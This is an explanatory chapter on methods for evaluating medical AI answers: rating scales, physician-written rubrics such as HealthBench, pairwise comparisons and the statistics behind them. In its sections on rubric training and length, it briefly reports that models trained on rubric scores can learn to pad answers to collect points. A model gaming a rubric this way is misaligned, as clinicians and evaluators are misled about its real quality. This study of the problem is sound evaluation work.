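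Under OMNI's unusual scoring rule, reviewers picture the answer an expert would give, start at "strongly disagree", and move up only if the answer under review has no flaw that rules out the higher score. The most serious flaw in a dimension therefore sets its score, and correct paragraphs can't make up for a dangerous one. The rule depends on reviewers being able to picture an expert answer, but eight of the 15 clinicians in the pilot were only "somewhat confident" that they could.

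Those clinicians gave 9,600 ratings to 250 outputs, including answers to patients' questions, letters between doctors, and medical images and videos. Two reviewers chose the same option 31% to 53% of the time, depending on the task. When Cornelisse and colleagues merged the two "agree" options and the two "disagree" options, agreement rose to between 59% and 80%. They take this as a sign that many reviewers who chose different options differed only in how strongly they agreed or disagreed. That is partly right, but merging options raises agreement even between people who answer at random, from 25% with four options to 50% with two. All 15 clinicians said they would use OMNI again, but all were investigators on the study.

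It is doubtful that one scale can serve every task. Yang and colleagues reviewed 71 studies and concluded that it would be difficult for a single universal standard to cover the different uses of medical AI. OMNI's pilot offers some support for this, since reviewers marked referencing "not applicable" in more than half of their ratings of doctors' letters.

### AI and physician notes from 97 visits

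*Assessing the quality of AI-generated clinical notes* (Palm, Manikantan and colleagues, 2025) used a modified PDQI-9 to compare physicians' notes with those of an ambient scribe, software that listens to a visit and drafts the note. For each of 97 recorded outpatient visits in five specialties, the software wrote one note and a specialist who had not been at the visit wrote another from the same recording and transcript. Two reviewers from that specialty scored both notes without knowing who or what had written them. Palm and colleagues dropped the "up to date" item from the PDQI-9, added items for fairness and suitability for the specialty, and asked reviewers separately whether any inaccuracy was a hallucination, meaning invented content.

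| Measure | Physician notes | AI notes |
|---|---|---|
| Succinct | 4.40 | 3.72 |
| Internally consistent | 4.47 | 4.31 |
| Accurate | 4.13 | 3.98 |
| Organized | 4.01 | 4.19 |
| Thorough | 3.80 | 4.22 |
| Average of all ten items | 4.25 | 4.20 |
| Hallucination present | 20% | 31% |
| Preferred overall | 39% | 47% |

The physicians' notes had the higher average, but reviewers preferred the AI notes more often. The average counts all ten items equally, and by far the largest gap was in brevity, where the physicians' notes scored higher. Without that item, the AI notes would lead by about 0.02 points. Which notes have the higher average therefore depends on whether brevity should count for a tenth of the total, which can't be determined from the data.

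The hallucination rates are more informative but need careful interpretation. A 20% rate in specialists' notes seems high and may include misheard or inferred details as well as inventions. The yes/no question also did not measure how serious each invention was. Still, the same reviewers applied the same definition to both sets of notes, so the 11-point difference deserves attention.

One physician wrote all the comparison notes in each specialty, so the results partly reflect five people's writing habits. In obstetrics and gynaecology, the two reviewers preferred the physician's note 88% and 65% of the time, perhaps because that physician wrote unusually good notes. The reviewers saw the notes labelled "Model 1" and "Model 2", and could have learned to recognise each style if the labels stayed fixed. All the authors had commercial ties to Suki, which makes the scribe.

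### Ceilings, halos and strict reviewers

A ceiling effect occurs when most answers score at or near the top of the scale, which leaves little room to separate them. In *How well do large language models answer postoperative lumbar fusion questions?*, experts gave three models median accuracy scores of 4.0, 3.8 and 4.0 out of 4. The effect can look like excellent agreement. In Palm and colleagues' study, both sets of notes averaged about 4.8 out of 5 for fairness, and the measure of agreement, which checks how close reviewers' scores are, ranged from 0.92 to 1.00. Chance-corrected measures reveal the problem. For "comprehensible" in PDSQI-9, the median was 5 but alpha, which corrects for chance, was only 0.15. The researchers had tried to make the models write incomprehensible summaries and largely failed. An evaluator who finds a ceiling effect can use harder cases, write anchors that distinguish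 good answers from excellent ones, or have reviewers compare answers directly.

A halo effect occurs when a reviewer's general impression of an answer influences their score on every dimension, so that a fluent answer also gets high marks for accuracy. To detect it, the evaluator can compare the correlation between a reviewer's scores on different dimensions with the correlation between different reviewers' scores on the same dimension. If the first is high and the second is low, the scores mostly reflect each reviewer's overall impression. An emergency-medicine study of PDQI-9 found this pattern. Scores on the items rose and fell together, but reviewers barely agreed with one another. A strong halo effect also raises Cronbach's alpha, a common measure of how consistent a scale's items are with each other, so a high alpha is weak evidence of quality.

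PDSQI-9 seems less affected by a halo. The largest common pattern in its eight five-point items accounted for about a third of the variation in scores, whereas a complete halo would account for nearly all of it. In the 97-visit study, reviewers marked the AI notes up for thoroughness and down for brevity, which also suggests a limited halo. *Ambient Scribe Technology in Simulated Patient Encounters Across Specialties* reported that cardiology notes scored 3.3 out of 5 for both accuracy and freedom from bias, while neurology notes scored 4.4 and 4.5. A halo could explain why the two scores were so similar within each specialty, since poor accuracy has no obvious link to bias. But the cardiology reviewers may simply have been stricter, and the difference in total scores between specialties was not statistically significant. Reviewers can reduce a halo by scoring one dimension across all the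 answers before starting the next, and by marking the words that justify each low score.

When several people score the same answers, a strict reviewer is easy to spot because their average is well below the others'. Palm and colleagues found such a "hard grader" in cardiology. The reviewer scored both notes for every visit, so this did little harm to the main comparison, but cardiology's scores could not be compared with other specialties'. The PDSQI-9 study measured reliability with a type of ICC that reflects consistency, so a reviewer who always scored one point lower than everyone else would not reduce it. If a hospital accepted only summaries scoring 4 or more, however, that reviewer could greatly affect which ones were accepted. Subtracting each reviewer's average corrects for strictness, but only if the reviewers scored answers of similar quality.

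### Averages that hide a dangerous error

Suppose two systems each write a discharge summary for the 88-year-old with the head injury, who in this example takes warfarin. Reviewers score each summary for organisation, clarity, brevity and safety. The first is well organised, clear and brief, but it tells her family doctor to restart warfarin at twice the correct dose, so it scores 5, 5, 5 and 1. The second is a little repetitive and has other small flaws, such as a slightly vague follow-up date, so it scores 4 on all four. Both summaries average 4.0, even though only the first contains a potentially fatal error.

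Giving safety double weight lowers the first summary's score to 3.4, but that summary would still score higher than a clumsy but harmless one that scored 3 on every scale. The evaluator could instead use one of three other remedies.

| Method | 5, 5, 5, 1 | 4, 4, 4, 4 | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 4.0 | 4.0 | Good style offsets danger |
| Safety veto | Rejected | 4.0 | One mistaken reviewer can reject a safe summary |
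| Separate reporting | Style 5.0, safety 1 | Style 4.0, safety 4 | Someone still has to decide what is acceptable |
| Minimum of 3 on every item | Rejected | Accepted | Wordiness can fail a summary as surely as danger |

Letting any one reviewer veto a text suits decisions about whether to use that text, but each added reviewer brings more false alarms. If three reviewers each wrongly veto 5% of safe summaries, independently of one another, together they will reject about 14% of the safe ones. A second specialist should therefore check each veto.

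The effect of a minimum score depends heavily on the anchors. PDSQI-9's anchors for thoroughness count pertinent omissions without grading how much harm each could do. A summary that left out only the patient's warfarin would score 3 for thoroughness, which would pass a minimum of 3. If it scored 5 on the other seven five-point items, it would average 4.75.

Separate reporting keeps the most information and is the best default for comparing systems. *Evaluation and comparison of large language model responses to patient questions* used it for advice on human papillomavirus. Five gynaecology experts scored 90 answers on five dimensions and recorded whether each answer contained a major error or could cause harm.

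Combining reviewers' scores can also hide harm. If two reviewers miss the warfarin error and score safety 5, while the third catches it and gives a 1, the mean is 3.7 and the median is 5. QUEST allows either, but here the median hides the only correct score. Averaging over many summaries can hide harm too. If one summary in a hundred scores 1 for safety and the rest score 5, the average falls by only 0.04, less than the gap between the physicians' notes and the AI notes in the 97-visit study. Evaluators should therefore report the number of dangerous summaries alongside the average and describe the error in each.

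## Scoring answers against rubrics written for each case

Unlike a rating scale, a rubric can direct reviewers to look for a specific detail, such as warfarin. Physicians write a list of criteria for one case, and a grader marks each criterion met or not met. The grader may be another physician, but large tests mostly use an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers in place of a person.

### Writing and scoring a rubric

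Physicians often start a rubric by writing an ideal answer. Ismail, Chen and Merali (2026), in *A Rubric-Based Controlled Comparison of Frontier Language Models*, had clinicians describe a difficult case from their own specialty, draft the answer they would want, and split it into separate claims. Each claim became a criterion with a weight from 1 (trivial) to 5 (critical), and a second clinician checked the list for gaps and badly chosen weights. The five cases had 184 criteria in total. Splitting the claims matters because the grader can only mark each criterion yes or no. If a criterion read "chooses a safe antibiotic and explains the choice", neither mark would be right for an answer that chose a safe antibiotic but didn't explain why.

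Many rubrics also have criteria with negative points. These describe faults, so "met" means that the answer contains the fault. Suppose the doctor at the rehabilitation centre asks how to finish the 88-year-old's antibiotics, and two graders mark the same answer.

| Criterion | Points | First grader | Second grader |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says to check for warfarin before choosing a drug | +10 | Not met | Not met |
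| Asks about kidney function and allergies | +5 | Met | Met |
| Says what must improve before she switches to tablets | +3 | Met | Met |
| Recommends a full dose without regard to her kidneys | −8 | Met | Not met |
| Score | | 0/18 = 0% | 8/18 = 44% |

The score is

points for all criteria met, including negative ones / total of the positive points.

The denominator excludes the −8, so a perfect answer gets 100%. The answer in the table included a question about the patient's kidneys but then suggested "the usual dose" anyway. The first grader took that as a recommendation, while the second thought the question was enough of a caution. Either reading is defensible, and this disagreement accounts for the entire 44-point difference between their scores.

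An answer that met only the +3 and the −8 would score −5/18, or −28%. *Safety-Preserving Medical LLM Fine-Tuning via Bilevel Data Selection* (2026) describes the HealthBench rule, under which evaluators average all the cases first and then set the result to zero if it is negative. A system that scored −28% on one case and 80% on another would average 26%. If evaluators set negative scores to zero before averaging, the system would average 40%, and a dangerous answer would lower the average no more than a useless one.

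Weights matter because models miss some kinds of criteria more often than others. The three models that Ismail and colleagues tested met 80% to 90% of the trivial criteria but only 32% to 42% of the critical ones. The real gap is probably smaller, since there were only ten trivial criteria and the researchers kept only cases on which the models averaged below 60%. One obstetric case also accounted for 33 of the 55 critical criteria that all three models missed. Its central criterion was that asthma is a *relative* contraindication to labetalol, a blood-pressure drug, meaning that a doctor has to weigh the risk against the benefit. All three models ruled the drug out completely, which is a cautious mistake, but a yes/no criterion gives it the same score as saying nothing.

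Adding up points also assumes that each criterion counts the same way whatever else the answer contains, which is often false in medicine. If a patient is allergic to penicillin, good advice on how to take amoxicillin, a type of penicillin, should earn no points. Dhole, Clarke and Agichtein (2026), in *ExecRubrics*, tried to solve this by having language models turn rubrics into short computer programs with conditions and exceptions. On HealthBench conversations, the best program picked the better of two answers 53% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. They used a few broad criteria instead of HealthBench's own, so this was not a full test of the idea, but the result gives evaluators no reason to adopt the method yet.

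### HealthBench

OpenAI released HealthBench in 2025, and most later medical rubrics follow its design or react to it. It contains 5,000 conversations, most of which were generated by a language-model pipeline from material that physicians had listed, according to *Medmarks* (2026), a paper on a suite of medical tests. Then 262 physicians wrote 48,562 different criteria, about ten per conversation, each worth between −10 and +10 points. GPT-4.1 marks each answer against one criterion at a time.

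Thirty-four criteria recur across 3,671 of the conversations. They cover critical behaviour, such as sending a patient with an emergency to hospital, and several physicians validated each one. OpenAI also published a "Hard" subset of 1,000 conversations. At launch, the best model scored 60% on the whole benchmark and 32% on the Hard subset.

Other teams can reproduce HealthBench scores. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) reran GPT-4.1 on the Hard subset and got 15.7%, against a published 16%. But the full benchmark no longer separates models well. *InclusionMed* (2026), an independent ranking of medical AI, ran eight models, from small to leading ones, and the standard deviation of their HealthBench scores was no more than four points. The ranking dropped HealthBench but kept its successor.

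### HealthBench Professional

That successor, HealthBench Professional, came out in April 2026 with 525 tasks from clinicians, covering consultations, writing and documentation, and medical research. To provide a human baseline, OpenAI had physicians write answers to the same tasks with unlimited time and internet access.

The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks* reported the launch scores. GPT-5.4 inside ChatGPT for Clinicians, OpenAI's product for health professionals, scored 59.0, well above the physicians' 43.7. GPT-5.4 on its own scored 48.1, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 47.0, Gemini 3.1 Pro roughly matched the physicians at 43.8, and Grok 4.2 scored 36.1.

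These figures are not pass rates for everyday work, because doctors were deliberately looking for weaknesses in the models in about a third of the tasks, and OpenAI included the hardest conversations at 3.5 times their natural frequency. In a separate check before launch, doctors tried the product in their daily work and rated 99.6% of its answers in 6,924 conversations as safe and accurate. Both sets of figures come from OpenAI. The large difference between them comes at least partly from the choice of cases and partly from what was measured, since an answer can be safe and accurate but still lack half of what a rubric lists.

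The physicians' score of 43.7 is hard to interpret for a similar reason. Doctors write short answers. In *WHBench* (2026), a test on women's health, experts' answers averaged 94 words, while models typically write 200 to 500. A physician listing criteria tries to think of everything, but one answering a colleague may leave out what the colleague already knows. Some of the physicians' missing points must be harmless omissions of this kind, and others may be real lapses, but the total score can't show how many there were of each.

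The latest independent results come from *InclusionMed*, which ran each model eight times on every task in autumn 2026 and used GPT-5.4 as the judge. It reports scores by type of work but no overall score.

| Model | Treatment planning | Research and teaching | Assessment and diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.3 | 61.4 | 67.7 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 62.1 | 62.4 | 64.4 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 58.4 | 60.0 | 62.9 |
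| Gemini 4 Argon | 53.8 | 55.4 | 59.4 |

Both OpenAI models, tested without the clinical product around them, now beat the best launch score in all three types of work. Across the ten models the team examined most closely, the weakest area was gathering information. The median model earned 66% of the weight on criteria about asking for missing facts or clarifying the question, the help that the doctor treating the 88-year-old most needs.

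Developers can also train a model to earn rubric points. *Cura 1T* (2026) describes a medical model whose starting version lost points on HealthBench Professional mainly by omitting information. After its developers trained it on examples aimed at such omissions, its score rose from 50.3 to 66.2. Patients benefit if the model learned to mention drug interactions when they matter, but not if it only learned which extra sentences tend to earn points. An evaluator would need a different type of test to determine which it learned.

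### Criteria as expert opinion

A criterion records what one or a few physicians thought a good answer should contain. *GAPS* (2025), a paper on a rival benchmark, objects that HealthBench doesn't link its criteria to medical evidence or explain why one is worth more than another. If the warfarin check in the 88-year-old's rubric were worth +5 instead of +10, the second grader's score for the same answer would rise from 44% to 62%, and nothing in the rubric would show which weight was right.

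Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, extend the objection to the grading. OpenAI had reported that GPT-4.1 agreed with physicians about as well as physicians agreed with one another. But 91% of the physicians' judgments in that comparison were of items marked by only two physicians, who often disagreed. Kaul and Khurshid examined 5,105 judgments of factual accuracy and found that GPT-4.1 and both physicians agreed on 66% of them. No one established the truth about the rest, so GPT-4.1 could have been right anywhere from 66% to 100% of the time. The lower figure is far-fetched, because the model would have to be wrong every time either physician disagreed with it. Their main point still stands, since two doctors can agree and both be wrong.

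Kaul and Khurshid compared the criteria in HealthBench Professional with published guidance. About 86% of the criteria concerning clinical facts or decisions matched a passage in a guideline or similar document, so most of these criteria are not just personal opinion.

Kaul and Khurshid don't find this reassuring. Doctors follow guidelines in only about 55% to 60% of their care, so physicians who write criteria may be looking up the official answer instead of using their experience. They acknowledge that some of that gap is bad practice, but they describe an 87-year-old woman with heart failure who took diltiazem, a heart drug that can make the legs swell, and furosemide to drain the fluid. OpenEvidence, an AI tool that answers clinicians' questions from the medical literature, followed the guidelines and suggested more furosemide. Her physician had worked out that the diltiazem was causing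 the swelling, replaced it and reduced the furosemide, which worked. A rubric copied from the guidelines could have marked the physician's decision wrong.

### Errors that nobody foresaw

Like an answer key, a rubric covers only what its author thought of. If the rubric for the 88-year-old has no item on painkillers, an answer that recommends ten times the safe dose of paracetamol may lose no points.

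Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often rubric scoring misses errors. They took answers by OpenAI's o3 model to cases from HealthBench, HealthBench Professional and a third benchmark. A second model then inserted one error into each answer, such as a wrong dose or a missed drug interaction, and changed nothing else. An LLM judge marked both versions against the same rubric, and the two often got the same score. In one pair, the altered answer contained a hundredfold overdose. Clinicians reviewed a sample of the errors, and in 80% of reviews they said the error would change the diagnosis or the treatment.

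Rubrics worked best when a criterion named the specific fact to check. In a separate experiment with pairs of correct and incorrect answers, Farrow and colleagues removed the criteria that checked specific facts. The share of tied scores on the hardest pairs rose from 3.6% to 39%. A catch-all criterion such as "contains no false statements" can help, but the result then depends on how much medicine the judge knows.

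They tried two remedies. Adding criteria for known types of error caught more of those errors, but someone has to anticipate each type. Having a model check each answer against retrieved medical sources caught some errors that the rubric had missed. Both remedies also flagged some of the original answers, and those flags could be false alarms or real mistakes by o3. For now, an evaluator who needs to know about dangerous errors should also have a physician read a sample of answers without the rubric.

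### Length

Most criteria reward an answer for containing something, so a longer answer has more chances to score. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, normal and detailed answers to the same cases, and scores rose with length. Training a model on rubric scores can also make its answers longer. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a model trained to earn rubric points on HealthBench ended up writing answers 1.7 times as long. But the rubric-trained model in *Health-SCORE* (2026) wrote answers about half as long as those of the model it started from.

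OpenAI's response in HealthBench Professional was to subtract points for length. As the *KMed-31B Technical Report* (2026) gives it, the formula is

adjusted score = score − 0.0000294 × (length in characters − 2,000),

with scores between 0 and 1. Every 500 characters beyond 2,000 cost about 1.5 points out of 100, and an answer shorter than 2,000 gains at the same rate.

The length penalty is mild. A 300-character warning about warfarin would lose 0.9 points for its length but earn 56 (10 of the 18 available). Even the +3 criterion is worth 17. The penalty therefore discourages only text that meets no criterion, which seems right, although a busy doctor might prefer a shorter answer without the minor points. Developers can adapt to the penalty. *MDIA* (2026) instructed its diagnostic system to cut filler but keep every dose and warning sign. The system's average answer shrank from 4,383 characters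 to 2,789, and its score improved.

Across a whole test, the length penalty can still change which model scores higher. In the *KMed-31B Technical Report*, Claude Opus 5 fell from 67.9 to 57.8 after adjustment, which implies answers of about 5,500 characters. GPT-5.6 Sol's answers averaged about 3,100 characters and its adjusted score was 59.1, which implies an unadjusted score of about 62. Claude Opus 5 therefore led by nearly six points before the adjustment and trailed by about one after it.

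### The developer's own models

OpenAI wrote the length rule that put its own model ahead in that comparison. It also built both benchmarks, supplies the official judges and had the top score when HealthBench Professional came out. None of this proves bias, and a penalty for long answers is reasonable whoever benefits. But each design choice gave OpenAI a chance to favour its own models, even unintentionally.

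The evidence on the judges is fairly reassuring. Flathers and colleagues used three AI judges, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, to mark 20 models' answers to the 610 HealthBench conversations about mental health. The three judges ranked the models almost identically. After correcting for each judge's strictness, the researchers found no measurable preference among the judges for their own companies' models. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 came first even with OpenAI's judge, although its lead over the next four models was within the margin of error.

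An impartial judge can still apply a biased rubric. If OpenAI's physicians prefer the kind of answer that OpenAI's models tend to give, judges from every company will reproduce that preference. One check is whether the ranking holds on tests that others built. In *InclusionMed*, GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's models in all the main types of work on HealthBench Professional. On PhysicianBench, which OpenAI did not design, it completed 46% of cases and Claude Fable 5.1 completed 62%. But PhysicianBench tests a different skill, because models must retrieve data and enter orders in a simulated patient record, so the reversal is weak evidence of bias. OpenAI has made HealthBench Professional public, so a sceptical hospital can rerun it with its own judge and no length penalty.

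### ClinConsensus and its threshold

A system can earn a respectable rubric score by collecting easy points, such as for a polite tone and a reminder to see a doctor. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) tries to prevent this by requiring a minimum number of criteria. The benchmark has 2,500 Chinese cases in 36 specialties, each with 30 equally weighted criteria. An answer that meets nine or fewer scores zero, and each criterion met beyond the ninth adds 1/21 of the full score.

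| Criteria met | Plain share of 30 | ClinConsensus score |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | 30% | 0% |
| 10 | 33% | 5% |
| 16 | 53% | 33% |
| 30 | 100% | 100% |

To set the threshold, Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases and had other physicians mark the answers. The answers met an average of 10.2 out of 30 criteria, which they rounded to 10. The median was 9, so at least half of the physicians' own answers would have scored zero. The threshold therefore can't be the minimum that a competent doctor would write, and Zheng and colleagues say that it is not a safety standard. Like the physicians who scored 43.7 on HealthBench Professional, these physicians left out most of what other doctors had put in the rubric.

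Eleven models met between 39.6% and 52.1% of the criteria, but their thresholded scores were only 17.8% to 32.9%. Most of this gap comes from how the thresholded score is calculated, though Zheng and colleagues interpret it as a sign that many answers pick up scattered points without covering the case. GPT-5.2, the best model, met 52.1% of the criteria, an average of 15.6 per case. A model that met exactly 15.6 on every case, and so never came near the threshold, would score 31.6%, slightly less than GPT-5.2's 32.9%.

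Their breakdown by type of criterion is better evidence. The models met 60% of the general criteria on communication and safety wording, but only 39% of the case-specific criteria. In 160 cases, no model reached ten. One of these cases involved a patient on cancer immunotherapy with suspected lung inflammation from the treatment, and every model left out the specialist tests and the steps for managing the drug's toxicity. An evaluator could find the same pattern without a threshold by reporting the two types of criterion separately.

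ClinConsensus weights every criterion equally, which is a bigger drawback. It also has no negative points, so an answer that meets 20 criteria can score 52% even if it recommends a lethal dose. Zheng and colleagues leave weights and penalties for unsafe advice to future work.

### Med Evidence Bench and its sources

Zhao and colleagues addressed the complaint about expert opinion in Med Evidence Bench, where every criterion that makes a medical claim links to the supporting passage in a stated version of the source. An AI agent checked each criterion against a fixed collection of sources and reported whether the evidence was sufficient and applied to that patient. Physicians reviewed its findings and revised the rubric until it passed. Readers who doubt a criterion can look up the passage, which they can't do with HealthBench.

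The benchmark has 1,536 items at three levels, with 6,411 criteria in total. The first level consists of multiple-choice questions about guidelines. The second describes a patient and asks a specific clinical question. The third provides a real laboratory report with little context, and the model must work out what is wrong. Criteria are weighted, and a single safety-critical error sets the whole item's score to zero. In the earlier example, an answer that met all three positive criteria and also the −8 criterion would score 56% on HealthBench and zero on this benchmark. The rule works like a safety veto on a rating scale, and a single mistaken grader can distort the result just as easily.

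The ten systems scored between 97.5% and 99.7% on the guideline questions, 29% to 66% on the described patients, and 18% to 45% on the laboratory reports. Knowing a guideline is evidently much easier than noticing that it applies, though the levels also differ in format and scoring. The rankings also changed. OpenEvidence came seventh on the described patients and first on the laboratory reports, while Baichuan-M4, a Chinese medical model, came first on the described patients and second on the laboratory reports.

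On the laboratory reports, the models earned 77% of the points for picking out the relevant findings, but 16% for making the right recommendations. They earned 17% for matching the findings to evidence and 37% for applying evidence to the patient. Matching probably scored lower than applying because its criteria required an answer to state the rule and name a source, so a model that used the right rule without stating it lost those points. Part of the low matching score therefore reflects missing citations, which make the advice harder for a doctor to check but don't make it wrong.

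Links to sources make a rubric easier to audit, but physicians still chose its weights and decided which errors count as safety-critical. A rubric for the 87-year-old with swollen legs could cite a guideline for every criterion and still give points for the wrong dose of furosemide.

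## Comparing two answers side by side

A rubric requires someone to decide in advance what a good answer contains. Side-by-side comparisons avoid this step and let reviewers consider anything they notice. But the result shows only how one answer compares with another, not whether either is good enough to use.

### The procedure

Suppose two systems answer the doctor's question about how to finish the 88-year-old's antibiotics. The evaluator removes the systems' names, puts both answers into the same layout, and shows them side by side as A and B. The evaluator randomly chooses which system goes on the left, because some readers favour whichever answer they see first. *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) describes a stricter version, in which two reviewers each compared 50 pairs of clinical summaries, with each system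 on the left about half the time. The second reviewer saw every pair in the opposite order, so if both reviewers favour the left-hand answer, the effect largely cancels out.

The reviewer then gives a separate verdict on each dimension, because one plan for the 88-year-old may be more complete while the other is safer. *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026), a study of OpenEvidence that a later section examines, asked reviewers which answer was more accurate, more useful for care, better sourced, easier to verify and more complete. Reviewers could choose "much better" or "somewhat better" for either answer, or "about equal". The evaluator should name the most important dimension before collecting any votes, or they may be tempted to report whichever one has the best result.

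Without a tie option, reviewers who see no difference have to guess, perhaps based on something trivial such as which answer looks tidier. MedArena, the website where clinicians compare models on their own questions, offers "neither" as well as a tie. Without "neither", a tie between two excellent answers would look the same in the data as a tie between two dangerous ones.

### Why comparing can be easier than scoring

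*JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) credits L. L. Thurstone with observing in 1927 that people distinguish between two things more reliably than they score one on its own.

A physician who scores answers out of 5 has to remember what earned a 3 among the last forty, and her standard may drift during the afternoon. When she compares two answers, she only needs the two in front of her, and if she is strict, that affects both. She can also separate answers that would tie at the top of a rating scale, since two summaries may both deserve a 5 for clarity even though one is clearer.

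Comparison can also make omissions easier to see. A reviewer who reads a single antibiotic plan may not think of warfarin, but if she also reads a second plan that mentions it, she will probably notice that the first one doesn't. Comparison doesn't help when both plans leave warfarin out.

### Are comparisons more accurate than rubrics?

Feng and colleagues make the stronger claim that rubrics are "substantially less accurate" than head-to-head comparisons, particularly in fields that demand expertise. They cite *JudgmentBench*, which tested lawyers, not physicians.

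For each of 30 legal tasks, Yang and colleagues instructed Claude Opus 4.6 to produce excellent, good and intermediate outputs. Fifty-one lawyers then scored outputs against expert-written rubrics on some tasks and compared them in pairs on others. Single comparisons put the outputs in the intended order 66.9% of the time, while rubric scores did so 54.2% of the time and guessing would do so 50% of the time. The lawyers took a median of 1.9 minutes to compare two outputs and 4.7 minutes to score one.

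The gap looks much larger after pooling. Rankings from pooled comparisons had an average correlation of 0.91 with the intended order, while rankings from pooled rubric scores had an average of 0.15. About 17 lawyers compared each pair of levels on each task, and pooling that many judgments magnifies differences in individual accuracy. If each lawyer is right 67% of the time, independently of the others, a majority vote will be right about 93% of the time. If each is right 54% of the time, a majority vote will be right only about 64% of the time.

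Length complicates this result. The output meant to be better was also the longer one in 99.3% of pairs, so a lawyer who always picked the longer text would have looked nearly perfect. Yang and colleagues therefore brought back 12 of the lawyers to judge 300 of their pairs again. They kept each excellent output but replaced the weaker one with a new version that was longer than the excellent one. The lawyers had preferred the excellent output 70.3% of the time, and now they preferred it 43.7% of the time. A simple model splits the original advantage into a part L that goes with length and a remainder Q:

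before = 50 + Q + L = 70.3

after = 50 + Q − L = 43.7

This gives L = 13.3 and Q = 7.0, so about two-thirds of the advantage was associated with length. With length balanced, the lawyers would pick the excellent output about 57% of the time, not far above the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because nobody scored the lengthened outputs against the rubrics. L is also not all bias, since a longer legal memo may contain more useful analysis.

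The experiment also had no planted errors, such as a doubled warfarin dose, so it can't show which method is better at catching them. The rubrics may also have been a poor match for the test. On about three-quarters of the checks of a single criterion, outputs from two different levels earned the same points. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, reports that an LLM judge that used the rubric to compare answers only matched ordinary rubric grading on US exams. The claim that comparisons are more accurate is therefore plausible for medicine but has little direct support. The claim that they are faster has better support, though Yang and colleagues suggest that the lawyers may have saved some of that time by relying on cues such as length.

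### The win difference and its margin of error

The usual summary of a set of comparisons is the win difference, the share that a system wins minus the share it loses. Suppose system A wins 90 of 200 comparisons with system B, loses 60 and ties 50. Its win difference is

(90 − 60) / 200 = 0.15, or 15 points.

Published "win rates" are less consistent because evaluators treat ties differently. If A wins 45% of votes, ties 25% and loses 30%, its win rate is 45% when ties count as failures to win, 57.5% when each tie counts as half a win, and 60% when ties are dropped. Readers should check which rule each study used before comparing win rates.

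To find the margin of error, count each win as +1, each loss as −1 and each tie as 0. The standard deviation of these numbers is

√(share of votes that were not ties − win difference²) = √(0.75 − 0.15²) = 0.85.

Dividing the standard deviation by √200 gives a standard error of 6.0 points, so the 95% interval is 15 ± 1.96 × 6.0, or about 3 to 27 points. System A appears to be ahead, though perhaps not by much.

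That calculation treats the votes as 200 independent opinions. Suppose instead that 20 reviewers each made 10 comparisons. A reviewer's strictness cancels out within a pair, but taste does not, and someone who dislikes long answers will vote for the terser system again and again. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (2026) gives the standard correction, called the design effect:

1 + (votes per cluster − 1) × correlation within a cluster.

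Here each reviewer is a cluster. With a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9. The standard error grows by a factor of √1.9, or about 1.38, and the interval widens to about −1 to 31. The 200 votes no longer rule out a draw, because they contain about as much information as 105 independent votes.

Recruiting more reviewers and asking each to make fewer comparisons narrows the interval. If 40 reviewers each made five comparisons, the design effect would fall to 1.4 and the interval would run from about 1 to 29. When clusters are large, even a tiny correlation can raise the design effect substantially. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* examined a general-knowledge test with an average of 859 questions per subject. The median correlation within subjects was only 0.001, yet the median design effect was 1.88, almost the same as for the 20 reviewers.

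Votes also cluster by case, since an odd case affects everyone who judges it. Feng and colleagues sensibly calculated their intervals twice, once by resampling questions and once by resampling reviewers. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) recommends calculating, before a study, the smallest difference it could reliably detect. An evaluator would need about 250 independent comparisons to have an 80% chance of detecting a true lead of 15 points with this share of ties, or about 480 comparisons if the design effect is 1.9.

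### Turning votes into ratings

With a dozen systems, some pairs meet more often than others, and a system that mostly faced weak opponents would have a flattering win difference. The Bradley–Terry model corrects for this by giving each system a rating. If the ratings of A and B are a and b, the model assumes that

P(A beats B) = eᵃ / (eᵃ + eᵇ).

A computer finds the ratings that best fit all the votes. The gap between two systems' ratings is the natural logarithm of the odds that the higher-rated one wins, so a system that wins 60% of its comparisons with another, with no ties, leads by ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.41. System A's 90 wins in 150 decided votes would give it this lead. Leaderboards often use the Elo scale, which comes from chess. Multiplying the gap by 400 / ln 10, or about 174, converts it to Elo points, which gives System A a lead of about 70.

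The model also predicts results for systems that reviewers have never compared directly. If A beats B 60% of the time and B beats C 60% of the time, the odds multiply to 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, so A should beat C 69% of the time. This works only if one number can describe each system. If A writes better discharge letters and C gives better advice on drug doses, the result depends on which cases they get.

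### MedArena's rankings

MedArena is the main public example of such a leaderboard in medicine. Its 1,571 votes covered 12 models, but Wu and colleagues left two out of their tables because those models had too few votes. The table shows the other ten, with Bradley–Terry ratings before and after adjusting for style.

| Model | Win rate | Rating | Rating adjusted for style |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 58% | 1139 | 1093 |
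| GPT-4o | 53% | 1119 | 1110 |
| Perplexity Sonar (Llama 3.1) | 41% | 1041 | 1051 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 41% | 1031 | 1023 |
| o3-mini | 35% | 1011 | 1022 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 38% | 1004 | 995 |
| o1 | 38% | 987 | 994 |
| Llama 3.2 90B | 33% | 976 | 964 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 23% | 882 | 932 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 20% | 810 | 823 |

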